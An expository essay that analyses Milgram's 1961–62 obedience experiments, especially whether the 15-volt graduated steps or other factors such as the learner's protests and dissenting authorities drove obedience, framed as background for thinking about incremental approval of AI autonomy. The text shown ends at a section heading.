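# Graduated escalation in Milgram's obedience experiments and what it says about approving AI autonomy

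## What did Milgram's participants face?

Between August 1961 and May 1962 Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale University, ran a series of experiments on obedience to authority. In a typical session a member of the public sat at a machine and, on the instructions of a man in a technician's coat, gave what seemed to be electric shocks to a stranger in the next room. The shocks started at 15 volts and rose by 15 volts at a time to 450. The stranger was an actor and felt nothing, though Milgram took care to hide this. In the best-known versions almost two-thirds of people went on to the last switch. Milgram, who wrote with the Nazi death camps in mind, wanted to find out at what point people would refuse to hurt someone on an authority's orders.

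Milgram's participants faced stepwise escalation, a series of demands in which each is slightly larger than the one before, so nobody had to decide at the outset whether to give a stranger 450 volts. How much of the obedience this explains matters outside the laboratory, since people often approve large changes in small steps. AI autonomy, the range of actions an AI system may take without a person approving each one, can grow in the same way. Any lesson for that case depends on what the participants saw and heard, and in what order.

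### Before the first shock

Milgram advertised in a New Haven newspaper for participants in a study of memory and learning. According to *Obedience to Authority*, his 1974 book on the whole series, the advertisement offered $4, plus 50 cents for carfare, for an hour's work and drew 296 replies. That was too few, so he also wrote to several thousand people from the telephone directory, and about 12% answered. He avoided Yale undergraduates, partly because they might have heard about the experiment from each other.

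*Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) describes the first published experiment, which used 40 men aged between 20 and 50. Typical participants were postal clerks, high school teachers, salesmen, engineers and labourers. The experimenter told them that the payment was for coming and was theirs whatever happened afterwards, so a man who walked out would keep the money.

Each participant met a second apparent volunteer at the laboratory, a mild-mannered 47-year-old accountant whom Milgram had trained for the part. A 31-year-old biology teacher played the experimenter, with a stern manner and a grey coat. He told the two men that scientists knew very little about how punishment affects learning, and that one of them would teach the other. They drew slips of paper to decide who would teach, but both slips read "Teacher", so the real participant always became the teacher and the actor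 the learner. Milgram thought the draw also made the teacher believe that he had run the same risk of becoming the learner, and that the learner therefore had no grounds to complain of unfairness.

The experimenter then took both men into an adjoining room, strapped the learner into a chair and fixed an electrode to his wrist, using paste "to avoid blisters and burns". When the learner asked about the shocks, the experimenter replied that they could be extremely painful but caused no permanent tissue damage. In a later version, which Milgram called the "New Base-Line", the learner also said here that a veterans' hospital had once found he had a slight heart condition.

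### The machine and the rule

Back in the main room, the teacher sat down at the shock generator. It had 30 lever switches, each with its voltage engraved on the panel, and a verbal label for every group of four, from "Slight Shock" on the left to "Danger: Severe Shock" near the right-hand end. The last two switches were marked only "XXX". Pressing a switch lit a red lamp, set off buzzing and clicking, and swung the needle of a voltmeter. To make the generator convincing, the experimenter gave every teacher a sample shock of 45 volts from the third switch. This was the only real shock in the procedure, as Gibson notes in *The Obedience Experiments* (2019).

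The teacher gave the learner a memory test. He read out a list of word pairs such as "blue box" and "nice day", then gave the first word of each pair with four possible partners. For "blue" these were sky, ink, box and lamp. The learner answered by pressing one of four buttons, which lit a number on top of the generator. After a wrong answer, the teacher had to say so, announce the voltage, press the switch and read out the correct word.

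In what Milgram called the key command, the experimenter told the teacher to "move one level higher on the shock generator" after each wrong answer. Under this rule, the teacher could not choose the size of the step or stay at the same level. The learner followed a fixed schedule of about three wrong answers to every right one, so a teacher would reach the top of the scale after some 40 questions. The experimenter also told the teacher to keep repeating the list until the learner got every pair right, so the task had no natural end before then.

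Before the real test, the teacher also rehearsed with ten practice words. The learner got seven of them wrong, so every teacher had already gone from 15 to 105 volts, one switch at a time, before he returned to 15 and started the test.

### What the learner did

In his pilot studies, Milgram tried the procedure with a learner who made no sound. He had expected the voltages and warning labels to hold people back, but virtually every participant went to the highest voltage, which left him with no variation to measure. He added protests from the learner to produce some refusals, found that mild ones were too weak, and made them stronger. He eventually taped the protests so that every participant heard the same thing.

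The script for the heart-trouble version, which Milgram printed in full, lines up with the panel as follows.

| Volts | Label on the panel | The learner's reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 15–60 | Slight Shock | None |
| 75–120 | Moderate Shock | Grunts from 75; at 120 says that it really hurts |
| 135–180 | Strong Shock | At 150 demands to be let out and says his heart is bothering him; at 180 cries that he can't stand the pain |
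| 195–240 | Very Strong Shock | At 195 shouts repeatedly to be let out and mentions his heart again; at 210 says he will no longer take part |
| 255–300 | Intense Shock | Agonized screams from 270; at 300 refuses to answer any more questions |
| 315–360 | Extreme Intensity Shock | Screams at 315 and, for longest, at 330; silence from 345 |
| 375–420 | Danger: Severe Shock | Silence |
| 435–450 | XXX | Silence |

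The learner first withdrew his consent at 150 volts, when he asked to leave, so a teacher who continued was shocking him against his will. At 300 volts he refused to answer, and the teacher could no longer justify the shocks as helping him learn either. Teachers usually turned to the experimenter at this point. He told them to wait five to ten seconds, count silence as a wrong answer and keep going up one switch per error, even though the learner had stopped taking the test.

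The voice-feedback version, which Milgram ran earlier, had much the same protests without the heart trouble. In the first published experiment, the remote version, the learner made no protest until 300 volts, when he pounded on the wall. He pounded again at 315 volts, and after that the teacher heard nothing and got no answers.

### What the experimenter did

A teacher who hesitated or objected heard one of four scripted sentences, which Milgram called prods. The experimenter used them in a fixed order and moved to the next only if the last one had failed. He began with "Please continue" or "Please go on." The second prod was "The experiment requires that you continue," and the third was "It is absolutely essential that you continue." If the teacher still held out, the experimenter turned to the fourth, "You have no other choice, you must go on."

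The experimenter spoke firmly but not rudely, and he returned to the first prod each time the teacher raised a new objection. A teacher could therefore object at a dozen different switches, give way to "Please continue" every time, and never be told that he had no choice. The experimenter also had stock replies to two worries. If the teacher asked about injury, the experimenter repeated that there was no permanent tissue damage. If the teacher said that the learner wanted to stop, the experimenter replied that they had to go on whether the learner liked it or not. In practice, the experimenter often strayed from this procedure, as Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014) observe in *Meta-Milgram*, a statistical synthesis of all the conditions.

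The experimenter ended the session if the teacher still refused after the fourth prod. If the teacher reached 450 volts, the experimenter had him give that shock three times before ending the session. Milgram scored each teacher from 0 to 30 by the number of the highest switch he had pressed. "Full obedience" means pressing all 30 switches. Teachers who did so were classed as obedient, and all others as defiant.

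This is a crude way to sort people. A man who stopped after 435 volts would be counted as defiant, while the obedient group included people who had argued and trembled throughout. One observer of the remote version watched a confident businessman turn within 20 minutes into a "twitching, stuttering wreck" who tugged at his earlobe, muttered that they should stop, and obeyed to the end. Of the 40 men in that experiment, 14 had fits of nervous laughter or smiling. Afterwards, the men rated how painful the last few shocks had been for the learner at an average of 13.42 on a 14-point scale. That is only what they told the people running the study, but answers from the heart-trouble sessions suggest the same. Of the 26 teachers there who had given 450 volts, 19 were unwilling to take the same shock as a sample.

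### The results and the forecasts

In the remote version, 26 of the 40 teachers went to 450 volts. In the voice-feedback version, where teachers could hear the learner begging to be let out, 25 of 40 did. In the version that added the learner's heart trouble, 26 of 40 did. Milgram also ran the experiment with 40 women as teachers, and 26 of them obeyed fully.

Hardly anyone predicted this level of obedience. Before reporting his results, Milgram described the experiment in detail to 14 Yale seniors, all psychology majors, and asked them how 100 Americans of various ages and occupations would behave. They guessed that between 0 and 3% would obey fully, with a mean guess of 1.2%. He later asked other audiences similar questions. Psychiatrists expected most people to go no further than 150 volts, about 4% to reach 300, and about one in a thousand to reach the end. When Milgram asked 110 people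 what they themselves would do, all of them expected to disobey at some point.

The gap between predicted and actual obedience is hard to interpret. Milgram granted that his forecasters were far from the real situation and that a description could not fully convey it. But people who watched sessions through a one-way mirror, and who knew exactly how the experiment worked, also kept underestimating how far the teachers would go. It is unclear how much of the gap the small steps explain. A forecaster picks a stopping point from a diagram of the whole scale, while a teacher decides only about the next switch. But the teacher could also see the whole panel, including the danger label, and unlike the forecaster, he had an experimenter a few feet away telling him to continue.

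Full obedience varied widely across Milgram's 23 conditions, which had 780 participants in all, so 65% is not a constant of human nature. It ranged from 1 teacher in 40, when teachers chose the shock level themselves, to 37 in 40, when they only read out the words and somebody else worked the switches. Haslam and colleagues pooled the 21 conditions in which going to 450 volts meant obeying the experimenter, leaving out two in which it meant defying him, and found that 323 of 740 participants (43.6%) obeyed fully. That pooled rate is not a better estimate of how obedient people are, because it averages over the variations Milgram chose to try, and he chose many of them to push the rate up or down.

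Milgram's conditions are numbered in two ways. His 1974 book arranges them by theme, while the Yale archive lists them in the order he ran them, so the version with women is Experiment 8 in the book and condition 20 in the archive. It is therefore safer to refer to conditions by name. The first six numbers are the same in both systems, so "Experiment 5" is the heart-trouble version in either. Some sources give its rate of full obedience as 62.5% and others as 65%. Gibson, who tabulates the conditions in the book, and Haslam and colleagues, who checked their figures against Milgram's handwritten data sheets, both report 26 of 40, or 65%. The 62.5% (25 of 40) belongs to the voice-feedback version, number 2. Milgram may have contributed to the confusion, since his magazine article *The Perils of Obedience* gave the voice-feedback result as that of "the first experiment".

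What produced these figures is much harder to settle. In the remote, voice-feedback and heart-trouble versions, every teacher faced both small steps and an insistent experimenter. Each switch raised the shock only slightly, and whenever a teacher hesitated over the increase, the experimenter pressed him to go on. The small steps, the experimenter's pressure or the two combined may have led people to continue to 450 volts, and the headline figure of 65% is consistent with all three explanations.

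## Why might small steps carry people further than one large demand?

In his 1981 paper *Another Look at the Milgram Obedience Studies*, the psychologist Stephen Gilbert argued that the small steps encouraged obedience in two ways. The first shocks seemed harmless, so teachers were already complying before they had any sign of danger. The shocks then increased so evenly that teachers never reached a qualitative breakpoint, a step that differs in kind from the last and so gives a person a reason to stop. A teacher who has just given 225 volts and balks at 240 has to explain, to himself and to the experimenter, what is wrong with 240 that wasn't wrong with 225.

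There is little doubt that the experiment started harmlessly. Milgram wrote that no one refused to give the first shocks, since people had come to help and the learner seemed willing, if a little nervous. In the heart-trouble version, a teacher had already pressed 17 switches, seven of them in the practice round, when the learner first demanded to be let out. But everyone's agreeing to start doesn't show that starting made them continue, because they might have gone just as far from a higher starting point.

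The claim that the demands rose evenly is more debatable, because only the voltages did. The label on the panel changed seven times on the way up, and the learner went from grunting to pleading to silence. According to Burger's *Alive and well after all these years* (2011), Gilbert himself argued that the learner's first protests changed the nature of the request, which allowed some people to stop. Other teachers found a reason to stop and carried on anyway. A lack of breakpoints can't explain why one of Milgram's participants told the experimenter "I'm not going to kill that man in there" and went on giving shocks.

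### The arithmetic of the scale

Each switch added 15 volts, which was a smaller and smaller fraction of the shock before it.

| Step | Increase in volts | Increase relative to the last shock |
|---|---|---|
| 15 to 30 | 15 | 100% |
| 60 to 75 | 15 | 25% |
| 135 to 150 | 15 | 11% |
| 285 to 300 | 15 | 5% |
| 435 to 450 | 15 | 3% |

On Milgram's scale, the proportional increase from one switch to the next shrank as the shocks became more dangerous. The voltage doubled three times in the first seven steps, from 15 to 120. It then took eight steps to double again, to 240, and the remaining 14 steps did not quite double it once more. If the 30 switches had covered the same range in equal proportional steps, each would have been about 12% stronger than the last. The first step would have gone from 15 volts to about 17, and the final one from 400 to 450.

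The effect of small steps depends on what people judge. Someone who judges the absolute level asks whether 300 volts is too much to give a stranger. His answer is the same whether he has just given 285 volts or nothing, so small steps should have no effect on him. But if he judges only the increase from the last switch, he asks whether another 15 volts is too much. Once he accepts the step from 15 to 30, he has no reason to reject the step from 435 to 450. If he thinks in proportions, the later steps should seem easier than the early ones, because each is a smaller percentage increase.

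Real teachers probably judged each shock partly by its absolute level and partly against the last one. The only shock they had felt themselves was the 45-volt sample. When Grzyb and Doliński (2017), in *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim*, tried that level on people in pilot studies for a Polish version of the experiment, the vast majority found it unpleasant but not painful. The sample would have given a teacher little idea of what 300 volts felt like, so it is understandable that he would compare each shock with the last. But he could also hear the learner, whose reactions did not grow as steadily as the voltage. Between 330 and 345 volts, an increase of less than 5%, the learner went from prolonged screaming to silence.

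### Why stopping might get harder

Milgram had argued in his 1974 book that the sequence also gave the teacher a reason to continue. After the initial instructions, he wrote, the experimenter never ordered the teacher to do anything new, only to continue what he was already doing. As the shocks grew more painful, the teacher had more to justify to himself, and one way to justify it was to go to the end. Stopping would mean admitting that "Everything I have done to this point is bad", while going on let him keep believing that he had behaved acceptably.

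Milgram's point complements Gilbert's argument because they cover different parts of the scale. At the first switch, a teacher has no earlier shocks to justify, so Milgram's point can't explain why he starts, but the harmlessness of the first shock can. By the twentieth switch, the shocks no longer seem harmless, but he has 19 earlier ones to justify.

Milgram did not think that the sequence did all the work. He listed it among several "binding factors" that kept people in their seats, along with their promise to help, the rudeness of challenging the experimenter, and anxiety about defying an authority. He summed up his theory in a short formula. A person obeys when

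B > s − r

where B is the strength of the binding factors, s is the strain of hurting someone, and r is whatever the person does to relieve that strain. Each new shock should raise B, because there is more to justify. But the learner's protests raise s at the same time. Whether a teacher becomes more or less likely to stop as the voltage climbs depends on which of them grows faster, and the formula gives no way of telling. Most of the other binding factors do not need small steps at all. Refusing the experimenter to his face would be awkward even if he asked for 450 volts straight away.

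Jerry Burger, who published a partial replication of the experiment in 2009, gives two reasons why pressing one switch makes the next easier to press. People like to be consistent, and they learn about themselves from what they do. After giving several shocks, a teacher may come to see himself as someone who gives shocks in this setting, or who follows the experimenter's instructions even when the learner protests.

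This change in self-image is incompatible with Milgram's theory. He thought obedient participants entered an "agentic state," in which they saw themselves as carrying out another person's wishes and didn't feel responsible. He wrote that people's actions in that state don't affect how they see themselves. This is hard to reconcile with his own account of the sequence, because someone who feels no responsibility has no need to justify earlier shocks by continuing. Milgram acknowledged that some participants entered the agentic state only partially, and he took their visible tension as evidence of this. His point about justification would then apply mainly to people who still felt responsible. But in Burger's replication, participants who expressed a sense of responsibility were much more likely to have stopped.

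### The foot-in-the-door experiments

Research outside Milgram's laboratory supported Gilbert's idea. People are more likely to accept a large request after accepting a small one, a tendency called the foot-in-the-door effect. The psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser demonstrated it in 1966 in two experiments, which *Techniques of Social Influence* (Dolinski, 2016) describes in detail.

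In one experiment, Freedman and Fraser telephoned housewives and asked whether a few men could come to their homes to list and classify all their household products. When this was the only request, about 22% agreed. Among women who had answered a few questions about their soap in an earlier call, 53% agreed. Perhaps these women felt that they knew the caller, so the researchers added two more groups. In one, women agreed to answer the questions but were never asked them, and about 33% accepted the visit. In the other, women only heard the caller describe his organisation, and about 28% accepted. Neither rate was significantly higher than with no earlier call. Carrying out the small request seems to have made the difference.

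In the other experiment, Freedman and Fraser tested whether homeowners would accept a large billboard in their front yards urging motorists to drive carefully. Only 4 of the 24 homeowners (17%) who had received no earlier request accepted. Two weeks before the billboard request, a different person had asked the remaining homeowners for something much smaller. Among those asked to display a small sign about safe driving, 19 of 25 (76%) accepted the billboard. Others were asked to display a small sign about keeping California beautiful, or to sign a petition on one of the two topics. In these three groups, where the topic, the task or both differed from the billboard request, 47 to 48% accepted. With only 19 to 25 people in each group, the percentages are imprecise, but the effect was large and appeared despite the two-week gap and the change of person.

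Grzyb and Doliński describe Milgram's procedure as a "multiple foot-in-the-door". They suggest that participation in Nazi persecution grew in a similar way, from painting a Star of David on a Jewish shop window to throwing a stone through it, and eventually to murder. This is plausible, but they acknowledge that nobody had yet demonstrated the effect in Milgram's procedure. That procedure differs from Freedman and Fraser's experiments in ways that make it risky to assume their result applies.

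The most obvious difference is that Milgram's teachers faced 30 requests, while Freedman and Fraser's subjects faced two. The extra requests might make the effect stronger. Freedman and Fraser's 1966 experiments showed that a small request can prepare people for a much larger one, such as a billboard after a small sign. But they have no bearing on the other half of Gilbert's argument, that people go further when there is no big jump to object to.

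Milgram's teachers also had no time to think between requests. While rehearsing his replication, Burger noticed how much the teacher had to do for each question. The experimenter had told the teacher to keep up a brisk pace and prodded him if he paused. Burger guesses that significantly fewer people would have continued if they had been given a few minutes to decide after the learner's first protests. If he is right, hurry explains part of the apparent effect of small steps. It can't explain the homeowners' answers, because they had two weeks between requests.

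The most important difference from Freedman and Fraser's experiments is that Milgram's experimenter insisted. As Milgram pointed out, a request only describes an action, while a command also demands that it be carried out. Freedman and Fraser thought that the effect depended on the absence of pressure, because someone who freely does a small favour concludes that he is the kind of person who does such things. The psychologist Daryl Bem later developed this into self-perception theory, which holds that people infer their attitudes from their behaviour when nothing outside them seems to explain it. A teacher who gave shocks because a scientist kept telling him to had an obvious outside explanation. When Milgram's staff asked people why they had gone on, a typical answer was "I was just doing what I was told." Self-perception therefore explains the early shocks, when people needed little urging,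 better than the later ones.

Teachers also knew from the start where the scale led, because they had seen the panel and heard the rule for increasing the shocks. The homeowners who put up a small sign didn't know that anyone would later ask about a billboard. Perhaps the teachers accepted a procedure that included 450 volts, without expecting to get that far, more than they were drawn into it step by step.

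### Three predictions

If small steps were the main reason teachers kept going, refusals should be spread along the scale, because each step looks like the one before and no switch gives a better reason to stop than any other. Suppose teachers were equally likely to refuse at each of the 30 switches. For 65% of them to reach the end, as in the heart-trouble version, the chance of refusing would have to be about 1.4% per switch. Out of 40 teachers, roughly five would refuse in the first ten switches, five in the next ten and four in the last ten.

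An even spread of stopping points would not prove much, since people who judge the absolute shock level could produce the same pattern if their limits varied. A cluster at a point where the learner did something new would be more informative, because it would show that many teachers were responding to him and not just to another 15 volts. That would count against the idea that people judge only the difference from the last switch, but it would still fit Gilbert's claim that they need a breakpoint to stop.

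People should also refuse far more often when the first demand is high. Burger guesses that few people, if any, would have pressed the 450-volt switch first. If someone judges each demand only by its absolute level, the order should make no difference, so comparing a gradual climb with a single large demand is the most direct test of whether the steps matter. Grzyb and Dolinski (2020) eventually tested Gilbert's hypothesis in *Multiple Feet-in-the-Door and Obedience*.

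A teacher who starts at 450 volts has not spent half an hour listening to the learner beg to be let out. The fairest comparison is therefore with Milgram's pilot studies, in which the learner stayed silent and virtually everyone went up to the maximum voltage. If most people refused to start at 450 volts, that would be strong evidence that small steps increase obedience, because neither group would have heard any protests.

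Finally, people who are free to choose the shock level should drift upward too. If another 15 volts always seems trivial, a teacher who has given 60 volts should feel little resistance to 75, whether or not anyone tells him to go up. This is the most demanding of the three predictions, because consistency can make the next switch easier to press without giving anyone a reason to press it. A man who wants to be consistent with having given 60 volts can give 60 again. In the standard procedure, the experimenter told teachers to go up after each wrong answer. If people without that instruction didn't drift upward, that would show that small steps don't carry people up the scale by themselves, though the steps might still make it easier for an authority to lead them up.

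## Where on the scale did people stop, and what made them stop?

In the heart-trouble version, 14 of the 40 teachers refused to continue at some point. The break-off point, the last switch a person presses before refusing, was 150 volts for six of those 14. That is where the learner first demanded to be let out. If small steps alone had kept teachers going, refusals should have been spread fairly evenly along the scale instead of clustering there.

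A plain count of refusals is slightly misleading because fewer teachers were left to refuse at the later switches. The table instead shows refusals as a share of the teachers still taking part. Where a row covers several switches, the rate is an average per switch.

| Point in the session | Teachers still taking part | Number who refused | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the 150-volt protest | 40 | 1 | 0.3% per switch |
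| At the 150-volt protest | 39 | 6 | 15% |
| At all later switches | 33 | 7 | 1.2% per switch |

Teachers were about 12 times as likely to refuse at the 150-volt protest as at an average switch after it. Chance is a poor explanation. If teachers had been equally likely to refuse at every switch, a rate of 1.4% per switch would have left the same 26 at the end, but the probability of six or more refusing at this one would be about 1 in 50,000. Milgram's script had also marked out this switch beforehand, so the cluster wasn't found by searching the whole scale. Psychiatrists had forecast that most people would stop by 150 volts, and refusals did cluster there, but far fewer people stopped than they expected.

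In *Identifying Systematic Disobedience in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (2008), the psychologist Dominic Packer compared where teachers stopped in eight of Milgram's conditions. In every one, they were most likely to refuse at 150 volts. Packer also found that the conditions with less obedience overall had more refusals at 150 volts but not at any other voltage.

This second result is weaker than it sounds. Packer had only eight conditions to compare, and refusals at 150 volts account for much of the drop in a condition's obedience rate, so some association between the two was likely. But refusals at other voltages also lower the rate, and they showed no such association. The changes to Milgram's procedure that made people more defiant seem to have worked mainly by leading more of them to stop at the learner's first demand.

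### The same steps with a later protest

In the remote version, the steps were the same, but the learner's first protest was the pounding at 300 volts. All 40 teachers pressed the first 20 switches, making 800 presses without a refusal. If the refusal rate had been the same at every switch, about ten people would have stopped by then. Milgram's list of break-off points gives the following rates.

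| Last shock given (volts) | What the learner did | Teachers who got that far | Number who then refused | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15–285 | Answered as usual | 40 | 0 | 0% |
| 300 | Pounded on the wall and stopped answering | 40 | 5 | 13% |
| 315 | Pounded again | 35 | 4 | 11% |
| 330 | Nothing | 31 | 2 | 6% |
| 345–375 | Nothing | 29 | 3 | 4% per switch |
| 390–435 | Nothing | 26 | 0 | 0% |

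Nine of the 14 refusals came right after one of the learner's two bouts of pounding, and the refusal rate fell once the learner went quiet. Nobody refused at 150 volts in the pounding version, but 6 of 39 teachers did in the heart-trouble version. The voltage increments were the same in both, so they can't explain why people stopped at different points. Milgram had also changed laboratories between the two versions, but a plainer room seems unlikely to have shifted the main cluster of refusals by ten switches.

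The panel label also changed four times before the first pounding, from "Slight Shock" up to "Intense Shock", and none of the 40 teachers stopped at any of these changes. Evidently the teachers treated the pounding from the next room, rather than a new label, as a qualitative breakpoint.

This supports half of Gilbert's argument, since people kept increasing the shocks when there was no breakpoint. But the learner's calm answers also gave no sign that anything was wrong, so a teacher who cared only about the learner's condition and ignored the size of the steps would have pressed the same 20 switches. Milgram pointed out that the answers may have reassured people, since they implied that the learner was still willing to "play the game". At 300 volts, the teacher lost that reassurance just as he heard the pounding.

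In the voice-feedback and heart-trouble versions, the learner protested earlier and much more fully. This changed where people stopped but hardly changed how many stopped, and 25 or 26 out of 40 still obeyed to the end. Milgram concluded that probably nothing the learner could say would reliably make people disobey.

### Was it his pain or his right to leave?

Packer thinks the people who disobeyed saw the learner's right to end the experiment as overriding the experimenter's orders. His evidence is that more people refused when the learner demanded to be let out than when he complained at 120 volts, cried out at 180 or screamed from 270 onward, even though each of those reactions marked a new level of suffering.

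Some teachers did argue in these terms. Gretchen Brandt, a 31-year-old medical technician in the version with women, stopped at 210 volts. She told the experimenter to ask the learner whether he wanted to go on, because "It's his free will." But she also brought up his heart condition several times, and said she didn't want to be responsible if anything happened to him, so her reasons are hard to separate. The script adds to the difficulty, because the learner first demands to be released at the same moment that he first complains about his heart. Milgram used this script as the standard for his later experiments, so in much of his data the effects of the demand and the complaint can't be told apart.

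The later switches are also weak evidence against the learner's pain as a reason for stopping, because anyone easily moved by another person's suffering may well have left at 150 volts. The people who heard the screams at 270 had already ignored a man shouting that his heart hurt, so it isn't surprising that few of them stopped. We can't infer much from their behaviour about how the original 40 would have reacted if screaming had been the first thing they heard.

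The remote version also fits poorly with Packer's reading. Pounding on a wall is not clearly a demand to leave, yet 5 of 40 teachers refused right after it, about the same rate as after the spoken demand in the heart-trouble version. The reasons Milgram recorded from the remote version are mostly about harm. One man thought the learner was trying to communicate, and called the procedure inhumane. Another, who had heard nothing about a heart condition, said that continuing would hurt the man's heart and offered to give back his cheque.

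Milgram came close to directly testing whether the learner's rights mattered. Some obedient teachers had told him that the learner had agreed to take part and couldn't back out on his own. So in one version, the learner hesitated over the release form and said he would sign "only on condition that you let me out when I say so". The experimenter gave a vaguely approving grunt. At 150 volts the learner asked to be let out, but the experimenter told the teacher to carry on.

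In this version, 16 of 40 teachers went to 450 volts. In a version with the same heart-trouble script but a different pair of actors, 20 of 40 did, and Milgram concluded that the difference could easily be due to chance. About a quarter of those who refused mentioned the learner's proviso. One of them, who stopped at 150 volts, said that they should respect the learner's wishes because the experimenter had told the learner he could get out. Haslam and colleagues also found no significant effect of the proviso after accounting for the other differences between Milgram's versions.

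The drop is four people when compared with the version in which 20 obeyed, and ten when compared with the original heart-trouble version, in which 26 obeyed. But those two versions differed in little except the actors. If nearly identical conditions can come out six people apart, a gap of four is very weak evidence of an effect. Packer could fairly reply that most teachers already assumed the learner was free to leave, in which case saying so would add little. Even so, if the learner's right to leave was what made people stop, one would expect an explicit promise to make more of them stop.

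The cluster at 150 volts shows that the learner's first clear protest mattered far more than his later ones. His later demands are at least as strong. At 195 volts, for example, he adds that the experimenter has no right to keep him. But few people who had ignored the demand at 150 volts stopped at any later one.

### Bringing the learner closer

Milgram got few additional refusals by strengthening the learner's protests, but many more by moving him closer to the teacher. In the proximity version, the learner sat in the same room, a few feet from the teacher, and 16 of 40 teachers obeyed fully. In the touch-proximity version, the learner received a shock only when his hand was on a metal plate. At 150 volts he refused to touch the plate, and the experimenter ordered the teacher to force his hand onto it.

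That order is as clear a qualitative breakpoint as any in the series, because the teacher had been pressing switches and now had to hold a struggling man's hand in place, though the voltage still rose by only 15. Even so, 12 of the 40 teachers obeyed and went on to 450 volts. With groups of this size, the difference between 16 and 12 may be due to chance, but Haslam and colleagues found that obedience clearly tended to fall overall as the learner came closer.

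Milgram offered several explanations for this trend but couldn't tell which was right. Seeing someone in pain may arouse more sympathy than hearing him through a wall. Hurting a person who is looking at you may be embarrassing. A person you can see may also be harder to put out of your mind. A man in the remote version said, "It's funny how you really begin to forget that there's a guy out there," and explained that he had concentrated on the switches and the words. The size of the steps can't explain the trend, because Milgram never changed it.

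### When someone else says stop

Far more people refused when someone other than the learner gave them a reason to stop. In one version, two experimenters took turns giving the instructions and seemed to agree until 150 volts. When the learner protested, one experimenter told the teacher that they had to stop, and the other told him to continue. "I wish you two would make up your minds," said one teacher. Several tried to work out which experimenter was in charge.

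According to Milgram, one of the 20 teachers stopped before the disagreement, 18 stopped as soon as it began, and the last gave one more shock. None reached 450 volts. Haslam and colleagues count 4 of 20 as fully obedient in the same condition. The counts differ because the condition had two parts. Haslam and colleagues used the count from the second part because the first ended at 150 volts, and not every teacher had the chance to defy the experimenter by then.

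Milgram's count of zero therefore doesn't show that all 20 people would have held out against the harsher experimenter for another 20 switches. But the higher count of four in 20 leads to a similar conclusion, since it is less than half the rate of full obedience across Milgram's conditions as a whole. Haslam and colleagues also found that contradictory instructions reduced obedience significantly even after allowing for other differences.

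Two more versions show how much depended on who wanted to stop and who gave the orders. In one, the experimenter took the learner's place in the chair, and a man posing as an ordinary volunteer insisted on the shocks. At 150 volts the experimenter called out that he had had enough, and all 20 teachers stopped immediately. In the other, one experimenter sat in the chair while a second gave the orders. Thirteen of the 20 teachers ignored the first experimenter's demands to stop and went to 450 volts.

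Milgram was right that nothing the learner did had as sudden an effect as a disagreement between the people in charge. In the heart-trouble version, 6 of the 39 teachers who heard the 150-volt protest stopped there. When a second experimenter took the learner's side, 18 of 19 did. Milgram inferred that people respond to signals from above them in a hierarchy and are indifferent to those from below, but "indifferent" is too strong. Some teachers stopped for an ordinary learner, and more did when he was in the room.

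The teacher's peers could have nearly as large an effect. In another version, three teachers shared the work, two of them actors. One actor read out the words, the other said whether the answers were right, and the real participant gave the shocks. After the 150-volt shock, the first actor said he would not go on because of the learner's complaints, ignored the experimenter's orders and went to sit in another part of the room. The second did the same after 210 volts. Only 4 of the 40 participants went on to 450 volts.

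One man said afterwards that the thought of stopping "didn't enter my mind" until the other two teachers put it there. Only four of those who refused clearly credited the other two in this way, and most denied that the pair had been decisive. Those who denied it were probably wrong, since 26 of 40 people working alone in the heart-trouble version had gone to the end.

Milgram suggested that the two actors showed participants that refusing was possible, that other people thought it reasonable, and that nothing terrible happened to those who refused. The actors also stayed in the room, so anyone who continued did so in front of two people who had just called it wrong. The change in the participant's task may also have mattered. When the first actor quit in protest, the experimenter told the participant to take over the reading. This was a new request and a natural moment to reconsider, whereas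 in the standard procedure he only asked for more of the same.

### Commitment or selection?

Of the 33 teachers in the heart-trouble version who went past the 150-volt protest, 26 (79%) went to the end of the scale. Overriding the learner once may have committed people to doing it again. That would fit Milgram's point about justification, because continuing past the protest was the first serious thing they had to justify.

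But selection could produce the same figures if each of the 40 teachers arrived with a fixed limit that nothing in the session could change. One would stop before the learner's first demand, six at it, and seven later, while 26 would reach the end of the scale without hitting their limit. The table for the heart-trouble version would look the same. The refusal rate would fall from 15% to 1.2% per switch because the people most willing to refuse had left, even though nobody who stayed had become more committed.

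The difference between the two accounts hardly matters for predicting what people will do, because someone who passes 150 volts will probably finish under either one. That is why Burger could end his replication soon after that point. But the difference matters a great deal for deciding whether small steps change people, since only the commitment account implies that moving up the scale made anyone more obedient than he was at the start.

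Doubling the number of shocks given before the first protest made no visible difference to how many teachers refused. Teachers had pressed 20 switches by that point in the remote version and ten in the heart-trouble version. At that protest, 13% refused in the remote version and 15% in the heart-trouble version, and 14 of 40 and 13 of 39 refused then or later. If commitment grew with every switch, stopping should have been harder in the remote version.

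This is suggestive but not a clean test. The first protest in the remote version came at twice the voltage of the spoken demand, which might have made people more willing to refuse and so hidden the effect of commitment. Pounding is also a vaguer signal than a spoken demand, which would have made them less willing to refuse. These two effects could have cancelled out, but we can't tell from these results.

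The version with two rebellious colleagues is a problem for both accounts in their simplest form. Milgram quotes several participants who stopped at 210 volts and one who stopped at 315. All of them had already continued past the learner's first demand and the first actor's refusal, so any commitment they had built up was weak enough for a new reason to overcome. The result fits fixed limits even less well, because if about two-thirds of people were simply willing to go to 450 volts, two strangers refusing to continue should not have cut the proportion to one in ten. People may well have differed in how much it took to stop them, but where they stopped also depended on what happened during the experiment.

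Andre Modigliani and François Rochat listened to recordings of the Bridgeport version, which Milgram ran in an office building with no visible link to Yale. In *The Role of Interaction Sequences and the Timing of Resistance in Shaping Obedience and Defiance to Authority* (1995), they reported that the earlier a participant began to resist noticeably, the more likely he was to end up defying the experimenter. Perhaps participants who objected early had given fewer shocks that they needed to justify, and objecting aloud made it harder for them to continue. Or perhaps those who were always going to refuse started complaining earlier. Milgram didn't assign participants to object early or late, so the recordings fit both explanations.

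Selection seems the safer explanation for most of the drop in quitting after 150 volts, because some selection must have occurred. The six people who quit at that switch were presumably not the six most willing to continue. Commitment may have added to the drop, but the break-off points can be explained without it. To detect its effect, an experimenter would have to have some people take more steps than others before the same demand at the same voltage, and none of Milgram's conditions did that.

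## Are the small steps what caused the obedience?

None of Milgram's 23 conditions replaced the 30-switch scale with a single large demand. He varied the learner's protests, the experimenter's behaviour, the room and the number of people in it, but he used the same generator throughout. His results therefore can't show what would have happened if the experimenter had told the teacher to start at the last switch.

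### One large demand

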